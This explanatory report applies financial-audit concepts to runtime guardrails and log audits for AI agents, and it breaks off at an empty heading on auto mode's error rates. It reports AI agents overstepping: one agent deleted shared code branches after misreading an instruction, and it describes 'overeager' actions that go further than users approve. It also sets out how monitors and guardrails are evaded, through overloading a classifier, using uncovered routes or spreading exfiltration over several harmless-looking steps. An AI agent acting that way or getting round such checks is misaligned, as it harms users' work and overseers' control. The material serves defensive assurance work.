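# How much assurance runtime guardrails and log audits give for deployed AI

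## The four kinds of control and what assurance means

Runtime guardrails and log audits are two ways for an organisation to keep control of an AI system it has deployed. A runtime guardrail is a check or restriction that applies while the system runs and can block an input, an output or an action. In a log audit, software or people later search the deployment log, the stored record of the system's behaviour, for violations. Both matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. A purchasing agent, for example, can search supplier catalogues, compare quotes and send out an order. Each request it makes to a tool, such as one to create an order with a vendor, is a tool call. A line in the deployment log might show that at 10:42 the agent ordered €4,300 of office chairs from vendor 5512 and that the guardrail allowed the order.

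Companies had to control clerks and accounting software long before agents existed, and most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from the auditors who check those controls. An internal control, in their usage, is a procedure that helps an organisation meet its objectives: a second signature on large cheques, say, or a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. Accountants have begun to carry the idea over to AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies a general framework for internal control, dating from 2013, to systems that generate text and code and can act on other software. (COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body that five American accounting and auditing associations fund.)

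### Preventive and detective, automated and manual

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's controls over financial reporting, and paragraph A8 divides those controls by objective. Preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud that could lead to a misstatement in the accounts. Detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred and could lead to a misstatement. According to the same paragraph, effective control often combines the two. These definitions also fit an AI agent fairly well if "misstatement" is replaced with "harm".

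Controls can also be automated or manual. Under Principle 10 of COSO's 2013 framework, which covers choosing controls, management considers this distinction alongside the one between prevention and detection. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of control.

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive (before the action runs) | A classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories, blocks a tool call that it judges harmful | An employee approves or rejects the tool call |
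| Detective (after the action has run) | Software reads the log and flags suspicious entries | A reviewer reads a sample of the log |

Many real controls are partly manual and partly automated. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, issued by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for federal agencies, describes such controls and gives the example of staff who respond to incidents flagged in system log reports. GAO says this may count as two controls, a manual one that relies on an automated one. Counting two is better for AI agents because either can fail alone. The software may not flag an incident, or the employee may dismiss the flag. COSO gives a preventive example, an agent that matches accounting records and posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. All other entries go to a queue for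 a person.

Both COSO and GAO hold that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones, because human error affects them less. This is true of fixed rules, such as a program that compares a vendor's number with a list of approved vendors and gives the same answer every time. But the classifier in the table is often an AI model itself, and COSO's guidance on generative AI starts from the premise that such models are probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. An AI model that guards another AI model works at the speed of software, but it may make errors that don't come from any rule someone wrote. COSO suggests that "control failure" may have to be redefined for such systems, with tolerances on several metrics.

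Detective controls also often come too late to prevent harm from an agent's actions. COSO describes a detective control as one that works after the initial processing but before the ultimate objective has concluded, such as before a company issues its financial reports. A bookkeeper who finds a false entry in November can correct it before readers see the annual report. But once an agent has paid a fraudulent supplier or deleted a customer database, a log audit can only find harm that has already happened. Finding it is still useful, because the company may be able to recover the money or fix whatever let the action through. GAO counts both as corrective action and says a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly that action follows. It also advises managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and to speed up detection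 in the rare cases where prevention would work better but they cannot implement it.

Logs matter even when a company blocks whatever it can, because many rules are poorly suited to blocking. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) sorts a purchasing agent's rules by whether a control could enforce them before an action runs. A control could enforce the rule that only approved vendors may receive orders, because the rule is precise and the vendor's number is visible in advance. It could also enforce a rule that purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval. It could not enforce a requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly, because no single tool call reveals unfairness and fairness calls for judgement. Koch leaves that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. In general, a rule is suited to enforcement before the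 action if the event can be observed beforehand, the rule is clear-cut, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late.

### Coverage, miss rate and false-alarm rate

Three numbers describe how well any of the four kinds works.

- Coverage is the share of the system's actions that pass the point where the control can see them. If the guardrail inspects the ordering tool but the agent can also place orders by e-mail, the e-mailed orders lie outside its coverage.
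- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the control fails to catch, counted here among the actions it can see. A guardrail that sees 50 orders to fraudulent vendors and blocks 40 of them has a miss rate of 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the control blocks or flags. If it stops 30 of 3,000 legitimate orders, the rate is 1%.

Coverage is the easiest of these to overlook, because a control can work very well on the cases it checks but check only a few. In COSO's purchasing example, a manager who reviews every purchase over $1 million may limit the company's exposure to large errors, but she doesn't review most orders. An automated check that compares the prices on all purchase orders with the official price list, with a supervisor reviewing the exceptions, covers every transaction. However, it checks only the price, so it wouldn't detect that an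 order was for unneeded goods.

The technical literature uses other names for these quantities. "Recall" is one minus the miss rate. Machine-learning researchers use "precision" to mean the share of a control's alarms that are correct, while GAO and other writers on internal control use it to mean how exact a control is in preventing or detecting the event it targets.

In an invented example, a company runs an agent that takes 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 would do harm if they ran. The problem is hard because harmful actions are rare, in this case one in 10,000.

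Suppose the company installs a guardrail with 90% coverage, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1% (also invented), and suppose the harmful actions are spread evenly, so that the guardrail sees 90 of the 100. It blocks 72 of those and misses 18. Another 10 never pass it. In all, 28 harmful actions run. For *H* harmful actions, coverage *c* and miss rate *m*, the number that run is

*H* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *m*)) = 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 28.

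A perfect classifier in the same position would still let 10 through. Stopping those requires moving the checkpoint or closing the other route.

The guardrail blocks 1% of the 899,910 harmless actions, or about 9,000. That is about 125 harmless actions stopped for each harmful one, and someone has to sort out these false alarms or the agent's work goes undone. A rate that sounds small in a product description can therefore be unworkable when harm is this rare. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% to bring false alarms down to roughly the number of real catches.

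The example makes three simplifications that matter later. It counts every harmful action as equally bad, though one deleted database may do more harm than fifty overpriced orders. It also assumes that harm sits in single actions. Koch points out that an agent may look harmless at each step while the steps add up to something unacceptable, as when it reads a confidential file, summarises it and e-mails the summary to an outsider. Finally, the example assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly, which is optimistic because anyone trying to get a harmful action through will look for the 10% of actions that the guardrail does not cover.

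The figure of 100 is the risk left after the company has chosen its model and decided which tools to give it. Those choices can matter more than the guardrail. Koch argues that runtime filtering alone usually cannot make an agent with broad access and a poorly defined remit safe, and that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

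### Reducing harm, knowing what remains, and showing it

Reducing harm, knowing how much harm remains and being able to show this to someone else are three different achievements, and it is easy to manage some without the rest. People often treat all three as one when they speak of "safeguards".

Suppose two companies each run the agent in the example. At the first, the guardrail stops 95 of the 100 harmful actions, but nobody has tested it. At the second, the guardrail stops only 60, but the staff have planted harmful test actions to see how many get through and have searched the log for real ones. They estimate that between 30 and 50 harmful actions run each month. The first company suffers less harm, but its managers can't know this, because they would have the same evidence if the guardrail stopped only 5. The second company can use its estimate to decide whether to accept that level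 of harm, pay for another control, or take the agent off the riskiest work.

The guardrail's own records do not show how many harmful actions it missed. In the worked example, the company could review its roughly 9,000 blocked actions and find the 72 harmful ones, but it would not learn that another 28 had run. The example stipulates a total of 100 harmful actions, but the company could not tell from 72 catches whether the total was 80 or 800.

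A month without reported incidents does not show that a control works. Under the PCAOB's standard for financial audits, an auditor may not infer that a control is effective because other audit work found no misstatements, and has to test the control directly. The absence of misstatements may guide only how much testing the auditor does. The same caution applies to an AI agent, perhaps more strongly, since many of its harmful actions, such as leaking a document, may produce no complaint for months.

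Unlike blocking, a log audit can examine the actions that ran, including those the guardrail passed and, if the log is complete, those it never saw. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the month's million entries will probably not find a harmful one, so the review is almost useless for catching harm, but it does put a loose upper limit on how common harm is. The log auditor also has a miss rate and has to estimate it.

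Assurance here means both knowing that a claim about a system is true and showing it to others. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects several official definitions, including "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The managers of the first company may be entirely confident, and they would be right, but their confidence is not justified because they have no grounds for it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, which traces the term back to accountancy, describes assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system. Measuring and evaluating give the company its knowledge, and communicating passes that knowledge to people who were not involved.

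That last step requires evidence that others can check. If the second company's engineers ran excellent tests but kept no record of them, a customer or a regulator has only their word. Figures are little better if nobody can trace where they came from. NIST's *assurance case* entry describes a document that would meet this need. It is a reasoned, auditable argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions behind it. For the agent in the example, the claim might be that no more than 50 harmful actions ran last month. The evidence would include the test results and the findings of the log audit. The assumptions would include that the planted test actions resembled the real harmful ones and that the agent could not act without leaving a log entry.

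Evidence that a control ran is weaker than it looks in such a document. Koch separates the guardrail from what he calls assurance evidence (logs, signed attestations, incident reports). Drawing on work about verifying that a guardrail executed, he warns that proof of execution is not proof of safety. A signed record may show that the classifier inspected all 1,000,000 tool calls, but not what share of the harmful calls it missed. The PCAOB makes a related distinction between deficiencies in design and in operation. A control is deficient in design if it would not meet its objective even when working as intended. It is deficient in operation if it is well designed but does not work as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the competence or authority. A classifier that was not built to recognise fraudulent vendors is deficient in design, even if it always runs as intended. One that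 recognises them well but lets everything through whenever its server is overloaded is deficient in operation, and a test under light load would not reveal the problem.

Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, because no amount of this work produces certainty.

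## How financial auditors test controls and decide how far to rely on them

Before financial auditors rely on a control, they confirm that it would work if people followed it, and then that people did follow it. The PCAOB sets out this procedure in AS 2201, mostly with clerks and accounting software in mind. For example, a company might require a clerk to match each supplier's invoice with a purchase order and a delivery note before paying it.

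### Testing design, then operation

In a test of design, the auditor asks whether the control, operated as prescribed, would prevent or detect errors or fraud that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. If the clerk who matches invoices to purchase orders and delivery records can also create those orders and records, she could invent a supplier, produce all three documents and pay herself. The design is deficient because the documents would match every time, however carefully she checked them.

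A walkthrough is usually enough to test a control's design. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks them at the important steps what the procedure requires. The PCAOB encourages questions that go beyond that transaction. By asking them, an auditor following an ordinary invoice might learn that the staff approve urgent ones by phone.

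The auditor then tests operating effectiveness, which is whether the control has in fact run as designed. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the clerk whether she matches the documents.
- Observation: the auditor watches her do it.
- Inspection: the auditor looks through paid invoices for her initials and the attached documents.
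- Re-performance: the auditor matches the documents again and compares the results with hers.

Auditors cannot conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. Observation covers only the time the auditor is in the room, and the clerk may be more careful while someone is watching. Her initials on an invoice don't show that she checked it. Re-performance is the test most likely to find initialled invoices that don't match.

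Tests also give more evidence when they cover a longer period or take place closer to the date on which management assesses its controls, and the auditor has to balance the two. An auditor who tests in September for a December year-end must decide what further evidence to gather for the last three months, given the length of the gap and whether the controls may have changed. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

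How much evidence auditors need about a control depends on how likely it is to be ineffective and how bad the result would be. Complexity, heavy use of judgement, a history of errors, and changes in the volume or nature of transactions all mean auditors need more evidence. They need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. They can leave redundant controls untested unless redundancy is itself an objective. They choose which controls to test based on whether the controls, alone or together, sufficiently address the risk, not on whether they are labelled "preventive" or "detective".

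### Automated controls and benchmarking

The company might instead replace the clerk with a program that blocks payment unless the three documents agree. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry lower risk than one that depends on a person, but only if the relevant general IT controls are effective. These govern who can change programs, who has access to them and how the computers run. Without them, a programmer could disable the matching rule on Friday evening, pay a friend's invoice and restore the rule on Monday. An auditor who tested the rule on Wednesday would find it working.

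Because a fully automated control generally doesn't break down through human failure, the auditor can use a strategy called benchmarking when general controls are effective. In the first year, the auditor tests the matching program to establish a baseline. In a later year, the auditor may conclude that the program is still effective without repeating those tests if new tests show that the general controls are still effective and the auditor verifies that the program has not changed since the baseline.

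An unchanged program may still depend on data that has changed. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, which works only as long as the table is right. Benchmarking also suits a control better when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the application is stable and a reliable report shows when the company's programs were compiled. It can suit purchased software especially well if the vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code, because the chance of a change is then remote.

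The auditor also has to establish a new baseline after some period, which depends on the circumstances. One factor is whether the control is sensitive to changes in the business. For example, a control's designers may have assumed that a file would hold only positive amounts. Once staff begin posting credits, which are negative, the control is no longer effective, even though nobody has changed the program.

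### Deviations, compensating controls and the absence of errors

The PCAOB accepts that an individual control can be effective without working every time, because internal control gives only reasonable assurance. When auditors find a deviation, they have to work out how it affects the risk associated with the control and the evidence they need.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, indicates roughly how many deviations from a control are tolerable. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control, and who wants most of the assurance to come from the sample, might accept a deviation rate of 5% or less. One who plans to rely on it less, or who has other tests to draw on, might accept 10% or more. Auditors can tolerate these rates because a deviation is often harmless. A payment without evidence of approval may still be a proper payment, correctly recorded. A deviation leads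 to an error in the accounts only if both occur on the same transaction, so the PCAOB expects errors at a lower rate than deviations.

A sample can make a control look worse or better than it is. If the control looks worse, the auditor does extra work but usually still reaches the right conclusion. If it looks better, the auditor relies on it too much and may miss a serious error.

When auditors find a deficiency in a control, they judge its severity by the misstatements it could allow. A deficiency, or a combination of them, is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The PCAOB states that severity doesn't depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. Several small deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness.

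A compensating control can make up for a failed control, but only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Suppose the matching program is faulty, and a finance director compares each month's total payments with the budget. If she investigates only differences above $500,000 and a misstatement of $200,000 would be material, her review doesn't compensate for the fault. It may still be useful, because such reviews can reveal that a lower-level control has failed.

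Auditors may not infer from an absence of detected errors that a control works, though errors they do find can count against it. Accounts can be free of errors even when a control is broken, if nobody has yet had occasion to exploit it.

### The audit risk model

Auditors combine their confidence in a company's controls with their own checking of its transactions, and they commonly write the relationship as a product:

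audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

- Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement.
- Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or detect it.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own checks then miss it too.

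Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk for payments to suppliers at 60% and wants an audit risk of no more than 3%. After testing the company's controls, the auditor judges that the controls would miss a material misstatement 20% of the time. The acceptable detection risk, which is the chance that the auditor's own tests of payments miss a material misstatement, is then at most 0.03 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2) = 25%, so the auditor can use a fairly small sample.

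If the auditor doesn't test the controls, control risk is set at its maximum of 100%. Detection risk can then be no more than 0.03 ÷ 0.6 = 5%, which requires a much larger sample. The controls are the same in both cases, and the 100% reflects missing evidence rather than a judgment that they always fail. Under this model, the company in the earlier example would get no credit for its untested guardrail, even though it stopped 95 of 100 harmful actions. Tests from a single good month wouldn't be enough either, because the PCAOB requires evidence that the controls worked throughout the period of reliance before the auditor can set control risk below the maximum.

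The model also separates the company's work from the auditor's. A good monthly review of payments by the company's own staff lowers control risk, while an outside auditor's review of the same payments lowers detection risk and can't be counted as one of the company's controls. The auditor can't rely on controls alone for any significant account, because the PCAOB requires some direct checking however good the controls are.

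Auditors rarely measure these percentages. The PCAOB lets them judge whether a deficiency creates a reasonable possibility of misstatement without quantifying the probability. Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is the chance of failure given that the earlier safeguards have failed. A forged invoice good enough to fool the clerk may well fool the auditor too, in which case the detection risk for that invoice is far higher than the auditor's rate of missing ordinary errors.

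### Checking every transaction with software

Auditors used to have to rely on samples because they could not read every invoice. Many now run software over a whole year's transactions, and the PCAOB has amended its standards in response. *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), contains the amendments and the board's reasons for them. If the SEC approved the changes, they were to apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. They cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic records, but do not address specific questions about auditors' use of artificial intelligence.

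An auditor might search for all revenue above a certain amount, or for sales where the shipping date doesn't match the invoice date, and such a search can return hundreds of items. Under the amendments, the auditor has to investigate these items and determine whether, individually or together, they indicate misstatements or deficient controls. The auditor may be able to deal with related items as a group, for example if hundreds of payments differ from their invoices because of exchange rates and the contracts allow for this. Unrelated items may need separate treatment.

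An auditor who selects only certain items for testing must also decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement and, if so, test them as well. Without this step, an auditor could test the 200 most unusual transactions out of 100,000, find nothing wrong, and never consider the rest.

Some accountants who commented on the proposal asked whether a search of the whole population that finds nothing wrong is sufficient evidence. The board declined to say that it is. In the SEC notice's example, the auditor matches all the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Both sets of figures come from the company, so the auditor may also need to examine a sample of outside information, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts.

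Checking every item removes sampling risk, the risk that the sample differs from the whole, but nonsampling risk remains. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books. Even if every customer replies, their answers can't be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. An auditor may also examine a false document and fail to recognise it.

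Much therefore depends on whether the records are reliable. The board worried that a company could alter information it receives from outside and stores before the auditor sees it. Auditors who use such information must understand where it came from and how the company receives, keeps and processes it, and they must test either those procedures or the controls over them. According to the SEC notice, the board had already found in its inspections that auditors were falling short in judging the reliability of company data and in evaluating flagged items.

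### What fraud and cost studies show

All this is theory about how to test controls, and the evidence on how well controls work in practice is weaker. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, is a survey of frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. Respondents each described the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey drew 10,276 responses, 2,402 of them usable, and asked about 18 controls. The table gives median figures for seven of them.

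| Control | Loss with control | Loss without | Duration with control | Duration without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
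| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| External audit of controls over financial reporting | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 16 months |

All 18 controls are associated with smaller losses, and all but employee support programmes are associated with shorter frauds. The controls probably don't cause all of this difference. Losses are about half as large in organisations with data monitoring, but the same is true of organisations with a code of conduct, and it is hard to believe that a written code has that much effect. Organisations with a code probably also have other controls and better management. Their size can't explain much of the gap by itself, since median losses ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the four size groups.

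The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a control prevented. If a company installs monitoring software that catches ten small thefts it would otherwise have missed, the median loss among its known frauds falls, even if its large frauds continue as before. ACFE mostly writes that controls are "associated with" lower losses, but it also claims that having a control "reduced" losses by more than a third on average. The figures support only an association. They are more informative about how fast organisations find fraud than about how much they prevent.

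In 19% of the fraud cases, the main weakness was that someone overrode an existing control, compared with 33% where the organisation lacked controls. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees and about a third from customers and vendors. Internal audit found 15% of the frauds and management review 13%. No other method, including automated transaction monitoring, found more than 5%. Financial control benefits a great deal from people who happen to notice something odd, and fewer people are around to do so when an AI agent works alone at night.

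The best-documented compliance costs are those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the United States passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom to make companies' financial reports more reliable. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) finds that larger companies generally pay more to comply, but smaller companies bear a heavier burden relative to their size. It also warns that compliance costs are hard to separate from a company's other costs. Congress has since exempted smaller companies from some of the requirements, and research suggests that this has given them financial relief.

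Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports a GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. The figures are a poor guide to present costs because they date from 2006, before the PCAOB replaced its original standard for these audits with AS 2201. But the pattern is what one would expect if much of the work of documenting and testing a control costs the same however many transactions the control handles. A small company that deploys an AI agent would probably also pay more, relative to its revenue, to document and test the agent's controls.

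### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

Auditors' methods work well for a guardrail that consists of a fixed rule, such as one that lets an agent order only from approved vendors. The rule is a defined program that treats the same vendor number the same way each time, and an auditor can verify that nobody has changed it. The vendor list corresponds to the interest-rate table. If the agent has permission to add vendors to the list, the rule can run unchanged for years and provide no protection, so the auditor has to test access to the list as well as the code.

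A classifier built on an AI model is less well suited to benchmarking, even though it is automated and the company can verify that its files haven't changed. An auditor who benchmarks a control assumes that an unchanged program will stay effective, which holds only while the inputs stay within the range for which the program works. For the accounting control designed for positive amounts, a programmer could have found that limit by reading the code. A classifier is trained on examples, and nobody can write down a complete list of the inputs on which it will fail. It may recognise a fraudulent order in an English e-mail and miss the same order in a Portuguese spreadsheet. The business changes that would call for a new baseline in accounting are occasional and fairly visible, but an agent may meet unfamiliar inputs every day, and an attacker will look for them.

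Purchased accounting software suits benchmarking because the customer can't alter it. A company that uses a classifier over the internet can't alter it either, but the supplier can, and suppliers often replace their models. The baseline no longer holds after each replacement. A company can reduce this problem by contracting for a fixed version and recording which version checked each action, but only until the supplier withdraws that version. Replacing the agent also matters, even if the guardrail stays the same, because a new agent may take different actions and phrase its tool calls differently. An auditor would treat such differences as a change in the nature of the transactions.

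Testing a control's design is also harder to separate from testing its operation when the control is a classifier. An auditor can judge the design of the invoice match by reasoning about it, which is how the flaw in the clerk's duties was found. Nobody can tell by reading a classifier's millions or billions of numerical parameters whether it would stop a fraudulent order, so its design has to be tested by running it on examples whose right answers are known. Re-performance provides less evidence for the same reason. If the auditor runs the classifier again on a logged tool call and gets the same verdict, that shows the classifier ran as recorded, but checking whether the verdict was right requires a judgement from another source.

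A classifier that inspects every tool call as prescribed has a deviation rate of zero, even if it misses a fifth of the harmful ones. An auditor who counted only deviations would find no fault with it. COSO sensibly suggests that companies set tolerances on several metrics for such systems, but one of those metrics would have to be the miss rate, which is much harder to measure than whether the classifier ran.

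The rest of the auditor's approach carries over more easily. A supplier's assurance that its guardrail works, whether spoken or written, is inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. Unpredictable tests are at least as useful for AI systems, because an agent or attacker could learn the pattern of earlier tests. Override is a risk in both settings, since an engineer in a hurry can switch off a guardrail much as an executive can approve a payment without the usual checks.

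Tolerable deviation rates need the most caution. Suppose an auditor allowed the guardrail to fail to run on 5% of actions, for the agent that takes 1,000,000 actions a month, 100 of them harmful. Up to 50,000 actions a month could then go uninspected. If the lapses were random, they would include about 5 of the harmful actions, and the 5% rate might be defensible if none of those was likely to be catastrophic. But if the guardrail lets everything through when its server is overloaded, and an attacker knows how to overload it, all 100 harmful actions could go uninspected without the rate exceeding 5%.

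## Automated guardrails that act before an action runs

The simplest automated guardrails check a proposed action against a list, and the most elaborate use a second AI model to judge whether the user would want it. Guardrails that use more judgement can recognise more kinds of harm, but their failures are harder to predict.

### Which rules a guardrail can enforce

A guardrail has only the information that exists before the action runs, so it can't enforce every rule a company might want. Koch scores rules on six criteria, phrased here as questions.

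| Question | A guardrail suits the rule if | It suits the rule poorly if |
|---|---|---|
| When must the company deal with the harm? | Before the action runs | Afterwards, because nobody can assess it sooner |
| Is the relevant information available beforehand? | Software can read it | It is missing or emerges later |
| How precise is the rule? | Someone can write it as a clear-cut instruction | It needs interpretation or balancing |
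| How much social or ethical judgement does it need? | Little | A great deal |
| Can the company undo a mistake? | Hardly | Yes, after a review |
| How clear is the evidence? | A log can show the outcome and who was responsible | The record would be ambiguous |

The approved-vendor rule scores well on every criterion. Koch gives a slightly lower score to the requirement that people can trace and replay every change the agent makes, because the recording has to happen during the run but the replay comes later. He also asks companies to rewrite each rule to name the evidence to keep and the person accountable, because an auditor would otherwise have little to test. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and has not tried them on real deployments, so they are best used as a checklist.

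Many of the rules people write for agents fail these tests, at least for the simplest guardrails. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers wrote in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The study's classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and labels from two human annotators on a sample of 180 supported a lower figure. The classifier tended to count a rule as enforceable whenever the rule mentioned a command or file that a permission setting could block, even if the setting couldn't express the whole condition. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, and permission settings don't inspect contents. A more capable guardrail might enforce some of the remaining rules, but it would have to read and judge the material.

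### Isolation and permission limits

Isolation is the most predictable mechanism. It confines an agent to one part of a computer or network, usually by running it in a sandbox, where it can open only certain files and connect only to certain addresses. When the agent tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks the attempt against the sandbox's settings and allows or refuses it, whatever the agent's reason. Permission limits similarly restrict what an agent's account can do. A purchasing agent whose credentials don't give it access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, even if it misunderstands a request.

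Isolation has a weakness because it doesn't account for what an action means. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a customer database over a web connection that its sandbox permits. The sandbox has worked as designed, but an auditor would call this a design deficiency if the company was relying on the sandbox to protect the database.

Isolation also takes upkeep and can block legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A company could let software choose a narrow set of permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests this approach with several classifiers. A fine-tuned language model,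 RoBERTa-large, withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did so for 11% but left more residual risk. In such a system, the operating system still enforces the limits predictably, but the limits may be wrong because the classifier that chooses them makes mistakes.

### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule checks the tool call itself, such as the text of a command or the vendor number on an order, so it can distinguish between actions that a sandbox would treat alike. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a rule-based gate made by their company, Pheo. The gate assigns each command to one of 33 classes by its consequences, such as destroying data or reading credentials. If a command fits several classes, the gate picks the most severe, and if it fits none, the gate uses a general class. The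 gate then applies the operator's policy and the agent's record to decide whether the agent may take that class of action unattended.

No AI model takes part in the decision. Taneja and Weber classified 200 commands under two different histories, and each command got the same class both times. An auditor could therefore replay a classification from the log and read the rule to see whether the classification was right.

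The same study shows why a gate should inspect the action and not only the instructions behind it. An agent following published instructions ran 144 commands, only 2 of which appeared word for word in the documents. About a third of the commands had a kind of consequence that none of the documents' code examples had. A company that approved the documents in advance would have approved commands rather different from the ones the agent ran.

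Fixed rules fail when the harm isn't visible in any single call. Taneja and Weber state that a gate that reads commands one at a time cannot detect a property that exists only across several, however its patterns are adjusted. Yang's tool, also called AgentTrust, keeps a record of the session and compares it with seven predefined dangerous sequences, which helps, but only against those seven.

Rules can also misclassify harmless text. Three releases of Taneja and Weber's gate treated a web address in documentation as part of a command that would run downloaded code. The corrections changed how the gate classified some commands, so an auditor who relies on benchmarking would need a new baseline after each correction.

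Both sets of developers tested their own products, and their results need careful interpretation. In one test, Taneja and Weber's gate stopped all 23 prohibited actions the agent attempted. A perfect score on 23 independent cases is still consistent with a miss rate of about 12%. Yang reports 95.0% correct verdicts on 300 scenarios, but these include both harmful and harmless actions, so the figure doesn't give a miss rate. Adding four rules written to match the invented web domains in the scenarios raises the score to 97.0%, which illustrates how easily developers can fit rules to a test. Yang sensibly doesn't use the higher figure as the headline result.

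### Classifiers that judge context

The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. An agent is right to delete an old copy of the code when a programmer tells it to, but if the copy belongs to a colleague, the same command destroys someone else's work. A fixed rule can't distinguish these cases unless someone has encoded who owns what. A classifier that judges context receives the conversation and the proposed action, and decides whether the user authorised it. It can be wrong about either the action or the authorisation, and nobody can list in advance the cases where it will be.

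Auto mode for Claude Code is the best-documented example in use. Without it, Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to software. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch honest mistakes and what the company calls overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident at the company, an agent deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server because it misread an instruction.

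Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and clean up old branches.

1. The agent opens the test file. Auto mode has an allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and these run without further checks. Users can add narrow rules of their own to the list.
2. The agent edits the program. Edits inside the project folder also run without further checks, because a classifier call would slow down routine coding and the user can review the edits later through version control, which records every change.
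3. The agent issues a command to delete six branches. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and most other actions go to the classifier, which in March 2026 ran on Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. The instructions include more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as destroying data or bypassing review, and a few exceptions. They also require the model to treat whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" shouldn't authorise deleting a whole batch.

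The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that the tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't sway the verdict. When the company included both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overeager actions. Including only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

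If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. This limitation matters for the stress test described below.

When the system blocks an action, the session continues. The system tells the agent why it blocked the action and instructs it to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and asks a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the system ends the process.

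Auto mode also suspends users' own permission rules when they are too broad, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that could do the most damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users as of June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

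### Auto mode's error rates

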